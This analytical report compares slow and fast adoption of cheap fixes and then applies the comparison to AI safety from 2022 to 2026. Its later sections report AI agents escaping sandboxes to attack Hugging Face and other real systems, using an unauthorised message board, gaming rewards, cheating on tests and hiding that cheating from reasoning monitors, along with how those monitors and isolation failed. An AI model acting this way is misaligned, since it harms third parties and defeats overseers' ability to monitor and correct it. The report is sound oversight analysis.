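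Societies neglect prevention when voters or employers give more credit for responding to a disaster than for averting one. Pandemic preparedness is the clearest example. Finally, an execution gap opens when many people must do something correctly every time and nobody checks. Central-line infections are the best-documented case, but the gap was wider in the Indian hospitals that Gawande visited, where birth attendants followed about 10 of 29 basic recommendations and only 4% washed their hands for examinations and deliveries.

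### Thirteen cases compared

In the table, "yes" means the mechanism's condition held, whether or not it caused a delay. The CFC entry describes the situation before DuPont accepted international limits in 1986.

| Case | Split costs | Burden on warner | Invisible benefit | Theory conflict | Normalized deviance | Execution gap | Neglect of prevention | First mover punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
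| **Slow** | | | | | | | | |
| Antisepsis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Leaded gasoline | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Asbestos | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| O-rings | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Central-line steps | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pandemic preparedness | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Clean indoor air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
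| Folic acid in British flour | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| **Fast** | | | | | | | | |
| Ether | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Drug packaging | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Y2K repairs | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| COVID-19 vaccines | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Slow cases with it** | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
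| **Fast cases with it** | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Split costs, where one group pays for a fix and another benefits, best distinguish fixes that were adopted slowly from those adopted quickly. The execution gap, which is the failure to put a fix into practice, and the burden of proof are the next most useful for telling them apart. However, an execution gap often appears only after a government or hospital has formally adopted a fix, so it explains poor results better than late adoption.

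In every slow case the benefit was invisible, meaning that nobody could identify the people the fix had saved. The same was true of three fast cases, including foil seals against poisoning, so an invisible benefit may make delay possible but isn't enough to cause it. Conflict with accepted theory explains little, because it was rare among the slow cases and ether, which was adopted quickly, had to overcome it too. Robert Kehoe's threshold for lead could count as an accepted theory, but that would add only one more slow case.

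Normalization of deviance and neglect of prevention appear only in the slow cases, but each appears in just two of them. Neglect of prevention may even have helped the COVID-19 vaccines, because a government that spends little before a disaster may spend enormous sums once people are dying, as the United States did through Operation Warp Speed.

Thirteen cases are very few. If the eight "yes" entries for split costs had fallen on cases at random, seven or more would have landed on slow cases about 3% of the time. But with eight mechanisms to try, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck could be as high as one in four. The cases were also not picked at random, and whoever fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out. Some entries are debatable. For example, a landlord who works in his own building gains from cleaner air, and millers passed on most of their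 costs.

The slow cases also had three to five mechanisms each, while every fast case except CFCs had two or fewer. Several small obstacles together may matter more than any one of them. But a long delay also gives each mechanism more time to appear and historians more to write about.

Leaded gasoline and CFCs have identical rows, so these eight mechanisms can't explain why leaded gasoline took so much longer. In both cases a large company changed sides, but General Motors did so about 50 years after the first warnings and DuPont after only 12. CFCs may not belong among the fast cases. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) includes damage to the ozone layer among its examples of late action. If CFCs were moved to the slow group, split costs would appear in eight of the nine slow cases and none of the four fast ones,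 which would make them look even more important.

### Interests and incentives

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) offered an explanation of why split costs are so hard to overcome. He argued that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest because each member benefits whether or not he helps. Small groups organise more easily because each member has more at stake. A large group needs to compel its members or offer a private benefit to those who join.

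This fits lead and asbestos well. A few companies stood to lose a lot, while the harm fell on millions of people, most of whom did not know they were at risk. It also fits the fast cases, if what matters is which side the small group is on. About 80 drug makers wanted one national packaging rule, and they got it within weeks.

Olson's argument is less useful where no organised interest opposed the fix. No industry lobbied against preventing catheter infections. The astronauts were a small group whose lives were at stake, so by Olson's argument they should have defended their own interests, but nobody had told them about the problem with the joint.

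In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and institutional failure, sorts such failures into three groups. In the first, decision-makers would gain little, or even lose, by doing what would help others. In the second, decision-makers can't reliably learn what someone else knows. The third consists of bad Nash equilibria, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz retells an example in which fishermen would all benefit if everyone put filters on their equipment, but each makes more money without one, and they can't punish those who refuse.

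Yudkowsky's first group matches the split-costs column, the explanation that works best. His second covers O-rings and asbestos, where the people who needed the evidence didn't have it, though others did. His third covers the miller who hesitates to add folic acid alone. The likely remedy there is a rule that binds every competitor, which worked for flour, CFCs and leaded gasoline. Surgeons who ignored antisepsis don't fit any of the three groups as easily, since they stood to gain from adopting it and Lister had published his results.

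The three categories are also broad enough that a determined reader could find one of them in almost any institution, including those that work. Yudkowsky himself warns against seeing the same fault everywhere. A better test would be to use his categories to predict which of several pending fixes will be adopted last.

### Manufactured doubt

Another explanation is that companies and their allies deliberately created uncertainty. One tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces four decades of campaigns in which some of the same scientists disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, CFCs and global warming, according to Harvard University's page on the book.

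Such a campaign can change its argument as evidence accumulates, as happened with beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) recounts that workers developed an incurable lung disease at exposures below the legal limit. The industry hired public relations firms and "product defence" consultants to argue that the limit was adequate. When that argument was no longer believable, the industry found a new reason to delay a stricter limit.

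Doubt of this kind can delay a fix only if the people in charge are waiting for certainty, which puts the burden of proof on whoever gives the warning. Delay is more likely if they would also rather not act. LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt* describes a 1980s panel on acid rain whose only dissenter was the physicist Fred Singer. The White House let him add an introduction to the panel's interim report saying that a remedy would cost too much, and the Reagan administration decided not to regulate.

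But manufactured doubt played a limited role in the cases in the table. The book passage quoted by LitCharts lists both asbestos and the ozone hole as targets of the same strategy, and LitCharts adds that Singer worked with aerosol companies on the ozone dispute. Governments agreed to limit CFCs anyway. No industry campaign explains the delays to antisepsis, catheter hygiene or pandemic preparedness. Manufactured doubt probably lengthened the delays over lead and asbestos, where companies controlled much of the research, but most of the slow cases occurred without it.

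The European Environment Agency's two volumes cover a wider range of causes. The first, in 2001, drew 12 lessons from 14 histories of hazards. The lessons included the need for long-term monitoring and the danger of "paralysis by analysis". For the second, Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode reviewed why businesses had ignored warnings. In almost every case, companies had expected to profit by continuing, though psychology, company culture and weak regulation also mattered. That agrees with the split-costs column.

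This agreement is not very independent. The agency chose most of its cases because people had acted late, so they can't show how often companies with the same incentives acted in time. Some of those cases also appear in this report. Some of the agency's advisers on which topics to include came from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, who had studied asbestos workers. The agency also asked people already closely involved in each subject to write about it. They knew the evidence well but were unlikely to be neutral. For example, the chapter summary on leaded petrol calls alcohol an "equally effective" additive without mentioning that it cost more.

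### Attributes of the fix

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread, looked at the attributes of the fix itself. Murcott's *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption* lists the five that Rogers thought mattered most. The Open University's *Diffusion of innovations* (2013) describes the first, relative advantage, as how much better people think the new thing is than whatever it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits what they already believe and need. The others are complexity, trialability (whether people can try it out first) and observability (whether they can see the results).

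Ether had an advantage over carbolic acid because surgeons could see at once that it worked. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued more generally that preventive measures spread slowly partly because the reward comes later. His examples in *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) include low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance.

In those examples, the person who makes the effort also gets the benefit, whereas in most of the slow cases here the benefit went to someone else. Drug packaging and Y2K repairs were both preventive, yet people adopted them quickly once they started, mostly because they had a deadline, set by a regulator for packaging and by the calendar for Y2K.

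Rogers distinguished between choices individuals make for themselves, choices a group makes together and choices an authority makes for everyone. The distinction matters a great deal for folic acid. Most British women did not follow the advice to take supplements before pregnancy, but a rule requiring millers to add it to flour can reach nearly everyone who eats bread.

Five attributes, three types of decision, the social system, the channels of communication and the efforts of promoters are a lot of variables for explaining 13 cases. According to Murcott's notes, Rogers derived the attributes from past research, but people can use them to predict the future. These cases can only test whether the variables explain a delay afterwards, which is much easier than predicting one.

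### The case for being slow

People who are slow to accept a fix that works are usually slow to accept one that doesn't. All of these accounts treat delay as a failure, but false fixes don't become famous. If British officials had acted quickly on every theory about neural tube defects, they would have told pregnant women to avoid potatoes, which one theory wrongly blamed.

Medicine offers the best evidence on how often accepted practices fail when tested. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment or no treatment. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

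The 40% figure probably overstates the share of medical practices that don't work, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and journals favour surprising results. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019), a larger study, found 396 reversals among 1,644 randomised trials of established practices, or 24%. Later reviews of the evidence confirmed about half of these reversals, while for the rest such reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. Even the lower figure means that doctors had adopted many practices too soon.

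Some of those mistakes were expensive. In 2008 the FDA used a faster procedure to approve bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer, a treatment that cost $88,000 a year per patient. Further research showed that it did not help patients live longer, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that doctors are reluctant to give up a practice once they have adopted it, so a false fix can last a long time.

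Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations* discusses these reversals alongside Gawande's essay and suggests that they may justify some doctors' reluctance. In one example, Gawande's own team coached birth attendants in northern India to follow a checklist of essential practices, in a trial covering well over 100,000 births. The results, published in 2017, showed that the attendants followed many more of the practices but that deaths did not fall significantly.

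Prasad and colleagues also counted 981 articles that tested a new practice, and in 756 of them (77%) the new practice beat the existing one. Journals prefer to publish successes, so the true share is surely lower, but doctors who rejected every new idea would have missed many good ones. Science-Based Medicine argues that medicine at least tests its practices and drops some of them, which alternative medicine hardly ever does.

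Cambridge Network reports that, outside medicine, critics of precaution call it a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death. To check whether governments overreact, researchers at the European Environment Agency examined 88 alleged false alarms. They judged that in only four had a government regulated a danger that wasn't there: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. The swine flu response caused some deaths.

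The count of four mistaken regulations in 88 cases may understate how often alarms are false. Many of the other 84 cases were real dangers, but some were still unresolved, and in others no government had acted on the alarm. If any of those alarms were false, governments were right to wait, and a count of mistaken regulations would leave those cases out.

The two errors can be weighed with a simple calculation. Suppose a fix has a probability p of working. It costs C a year, and if it works it brings a benefit of B a year. A proper test would take T years, and a useless fix would stay in use for L years before people gave it up. Adopting the fix immediately is better than waiting for the test if:

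pT(B − C) > (1 − p)LC

The left side is the expected loss from waiting when the fix works, and the right side is the expected waste from adopting it when it doesn't.

The British government estimated that adding folic acid to bread would bring £683 million in benefits for £85 million in costs. The Medical Research Council's trial took about eight years. If a useless vitamin would have stayed in bread for 20 years, adding it before the trial made sense for anyone who thought it had at least a 26% chance of working. With the critics' figure of £112 million in benefits, the threshold rises to 89%. Nobody had these figures in 1983, but they show how much the case for acting before the trial depends on the fix being cheap compared with the harm.

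The calculation also assumes that somebody is running the test. If a government waits 40 years because nobody is, the two thresholds drop to about 7% and 61%. This weakens the defence of delay in most of these cases. Congress never paid for long-term studies of leaded gasoline, no hospital ran the ward comparison that *The Lancet* proposed for antisepsis, and NASA never properly compared its O-ring damage with temperature. Folic acid was tested, but the long British delay came after the test.

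## How fast AI developers have adopted cheap safety measures, 2022 to 2026

AI developers have had several cheap safety measures available since 2022. Within about a year, they adopted the one that improved their products. Other measures took longer, and two companies discovered in July 2026 that they had left their riskiest tests poorly guarded.

| Measure | Fix date | Adoption date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
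| Training on human preferences | January 2022 | 2023 | About a year |
| Published safety frameworks | September 2023 | May 2024, as a promise by 16 companies | Eight months |
| Hiding a model's written reasoning from graders | March 2025 | Spring 2026 at Anthropic | About a year |
| Monitoring agents during security tests | March 2025 | August 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 17 months |
| Checked isolation of security tests | Before 2022, but first clearly needed in September 2024 | August to October 2026 | About two years |
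| Outside evaluators with deep access | March 2023 | Pilots only | Over three and a half years so far |

These dates are rougher than the ones for flour or petrol because they depend on what companies chose to publish. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and other developers may have done better or worse.

### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it to continue a document but not to follow an instruction, so it may answer a question with more questions. The method OpenAI published in 2022 corrects this in three steps.

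First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to each request and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores to minimise:

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, r₂ is the score of the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference, r₁ − r₂, into the probability that a person would prefer the first. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the original model discourages strange answers that the reward model overrates.

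Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the idea of training AI systems on human preferences in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Applying it to language models took little extra computing power, with the reinforcement learning using less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were all training chatbots on human preferences.

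Customers wanted the result, so this quick adoption is weak evidence of whether developers will pay for measures that only improve safety. The method also rewards whatever the raters like, which is one reason chatbots flatter people.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Developers test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it hacking exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They switch off the safeguards that normally block such requests, since otherwise they would learn only that the safeguards work. With the safeguards off, developers have only isolation and monitoring to prevent accidents.

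OpenAI had an early warning that models might cheat on tests. In September 2024 it reported that a model given a broken security exercise had used a fault in the test setup to get the answer, though this did no harm. In March 2025 the company showed that a second model could catch such cheating by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that newer models write out before they act.

By mid-2026 OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning in many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. But the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run the monitors on its hacking exercises. On 11 July, agents in those exercises broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's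 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its importance. The company connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

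Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's booster joint got lost at NASA in a similar way, but for years, compared with weeks for the warnings at OpenAI.

The missing precaution would have cost little, because OpenAI already had the monitors. The company needed computing power to run them on the tests and someone with authority to stop a test when a monitor raised an alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, since the company improved its monitors after studying the incident.

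Checking whether the exercises could be solved would also have helped. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the set, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents kept trying increasingly risky approaches to problems that may have had no solution.

By 26 August, about five weeks after discovering what its agents had done, OpenAI required that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they used tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

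### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to its first report, Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and the three organisations affected. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems.

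In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. For most tests, it had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, and only after the test was over. The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months.

It is unclear whether anyone had warned the company. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that it had not fully answered this question and that nothing in its reply indicated that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

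The remedies were simple: checking before each test that the sandbox was sealed, telling the model which systems were off limits, and running a monitor that could stop it. Anthropic put these in place within about a month and asked its outside testers to do the same. It was already willing to spend money on security, and that April it had begun a company-wide drive that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. But the drive overlooked tests, especially those that other companies ran.

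Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It first described them mainly as operational failures, but after a closer look concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. As with Lister's carbolic acid, the details of the fix mattered. Some of Anthropic's monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them.

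### Written reasoning and flawed training tasks

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In the same March 2025 work, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it. Developers can prevent this by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards during training. This takes little effort, though it removes one way of correcting bad reasoning.

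Anthropic agreed with the rule but did not always follow it. It found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the written reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise, for roughly a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

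This is an execution gap, like the one hospitals had with catheters, and the freeze did not close it completely. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. In another lapse, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

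Faulty training tasks seem to matter a lot. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave as much. OpenAI also found that a training run behind its incident had sometimes rewarded cheating. Neither company claims this was the only cause.

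Developers who catch reward gaming early may lose little training time. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed a model learning to game its rewards and discarded three days of training to remove the behavior.

### Safety frameworks and training pauses

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy in which an AI developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will need if it finds them. OpenAI followed that December, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. A policy like this costs little to write, but keeping to it can be expensive if the company has to delay a profitable model.

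In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* instead sets out public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is reasonable for any single company, but every company can make it. The millers who would not add folic acid alone had a similar reason, though they feared only a small extra cost.

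Yet both companies paused some of their work within months. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios reported that OpenAI also delayed Astra's release while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

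In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, even though the company had just tightened its rules. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after barring internet access and having teams of agents attack its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

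These decisions delayed OpenAI in a competitive market, so developers do sometimes slow down for safety. But the training pauses lasted only weeks and came after something had already gone wrong.

### Outside evaluators

A small group of outside researchers, now called METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Outsiders have been able to do such testing since then, but they have usually seen only what the developer chose to show them.

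After the Hugging Face incident, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says that, apart from the exceptions it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The ignored warnings came in May and June, so what the public knows about them comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

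A researcher from METR and another from Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details without anyone disclosing the removals.

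On 12 September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named the first four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

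This is much more access than outsiders had in 2023, but it falls short of the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but the published terms support at least part of their complaint. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses.

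An evaluator could take a developer's trade secrets to a rival. Still, Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The investigation is due to last at least eight weeks.

### What the law requires

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

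A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits from 2028. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice commit to using independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions.

California has also used older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

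According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also seeks orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices or hand over profits, which could matter far more.

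### Automated research into new fixes

AI systems may also make alignment fixes cheaper to find. In a study from August 2026, Anthropic had its Claude models work as researchers on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured success as the share of the safety gap closed:

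share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did not reduce the other abilities that Anthropic measured.

The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison is not very fair, because the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run and the humans could not revise their proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person presumably did much better than the human average.

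In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples.

The agents mostly refined published techniques. Of their proposals for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. So for failures that researchers can measure, there may be plenty of workable ideas that no one has tuned yet. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), so this kind of research needs its own monitoring.

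The larger problem is failures that nobody has thought to measure, such as Anthropic's own July incidents. Before releasing the models involved, the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so there was no score for the agents to improve. Anthropic also acknowledges that its benchmarks are only stand-ins for real behaviour, and it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

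## The debate over whether easy alignment would be enough, 2020 to 2026

For years before the incidents of 2026, people working on AI safety argued about whether companies and governments would use an alignment method that worked. An early round was about COVID-19.

### COVID-19 as a model for AI

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, used the pandemic to ask how the world would cope with a slow takeoff, which is safety researchers' term for gradual improvement in AI. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would feel fast, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

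Krakovna was not sure that a slow AI takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem, but she argued that governments had all of these chances with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had learned some lessons from SARS, but those lessons applied poorly to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Most Western governments had at least a month's warning and did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020 many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. She expected AI to be harder still, because its dangers are less familiar than those of an epidemic.

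Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought AI would be easier to handle than COVID-19 for several reasons. Governments took about two months to respond to the pandemic, which was too slow for a virus, but he expected them to have years to make the important decisions about AI. He admitted that there might be no crisis to force those decisions. He also thought the pandemic had raised many new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, whereas the underlying causes of misalignment would change little as AI systems became more powerful. Finally, developers can prevent a misaligned system from becoming a threat by not deploying it, while nobody can entirely prevent new diseases.

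Shah soon withdrew part of this argument. After another participant argued that governments had failed at simple, well-understood tasks, he added a note to his comment accepting that the novelty of the problems did not explain this failure. Krakovna doubted that the shortages were new in any useful sense, since anyone who expected a pandemic could have predicted them.

The extra time offers limited reassurance. Britain had about 17 years between SARS and COVID-19 to build up its testing and tracing, and it has taken twice as long to put folic acid in flour. When another critic objected that a pandemic arrives suddenly, Krakovna replied that what governments did in early 2020 resembles their response to an AI takeoff lasting months, while their preparations before 2020 are the better guide to a slow takeoff. Those preparations were poor. Shah's point about prevention is stronger, because a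 company can hold back a model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

In a later review of her essay, Krakovna still endorsed the analogy. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". But she thought governments had generally acted faster against Omicron, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning looks like an old one. If so, people might learn from small AI disasters how to avoid large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic did tighten their security tests within weeks of the July 2026 incidents, although OpenAI had another lapse that September.

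Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous system would easily find human allies to obstruct any response. He thought competent institutions would then require deep political reform, and he assumed that people would already have made any easy reforms.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written near the end of the pandemic, also predicts political fights and misinformation about AI, but with much less alarm about the result. It argues that the median outcome is what usually happens, so people should expect partial fixes that are good enough and pay less attention to the extremes. A commenter replied that the median outcome might be extinction. The objection is fair, because expecting the median outcome isn't reassuring unless we know the range of possible outcomes.

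### Ten worried employees

Krakovna and her critics mostly discussed governments. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined an AI company in a great hurry that talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do, but they have little influence, and at most they can make themselves less trouble to keep than to fire.

Any safety measure they introduce therefore has to require few resources, and it has to leave other people's work almost undisturbed or the company will undo it. Shlegeris sometimes pictured the group having 3% of the company's computing power. He thought ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if researchers elsewhere gave them ready-made techniques. He favoured AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, partly because a single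 team can handle most of the complicated parts of many control measures.

One commenter thought Shlegeris had far overestimated how much influence and money such employees would have. Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, said that almost every useful safety measure affects someone else's work. The one likely exception, he said, was monitoring that reviews the company's own use of AI after the fact. He also disputed the 3%. Ten people would be 1% of perhaps 1,000 researchers, and he guessed they would get 0.3% of the computing power, because the company would value their work less than other people's. He still thought that was enough to do something useful.

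OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents was close to Shah's exception, but the company had not extended it to the hacking exercises that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Shlegeris has since become less keen on relying on a few insiders. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), he says he is now more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He warns that this can also go wrong, because a company under pressure from regulators, its staff or the public will look for the easiest way to satisfy them, which may not be the easiest way to reduce the risk. Ontario's hospitals may have done much the same when they reported nearly perfect checklist use.

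### Hubinger and Dickens

Evan Hubinger expresses confidence about an easy-alignment world in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he argues there that the real world may be much harder. He says that most current models seem fairly well aligned, but that people can still check what those models do. He worries most about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because these reward a system for gaining money and influence. A system trained this way might develop long-term goals of its own and pretend to be aligned to protect them. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this cause at 20–25%, and he still considers it the most worrying possibility.

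He discusses the easy case only briefly. He writes that if developers just have to train away bad behaviour they can readily detect, they could still fail, which would be "particularly embarrassing", but he doesn't expect them to. He doesn't explain why, and he works for one of these developers.

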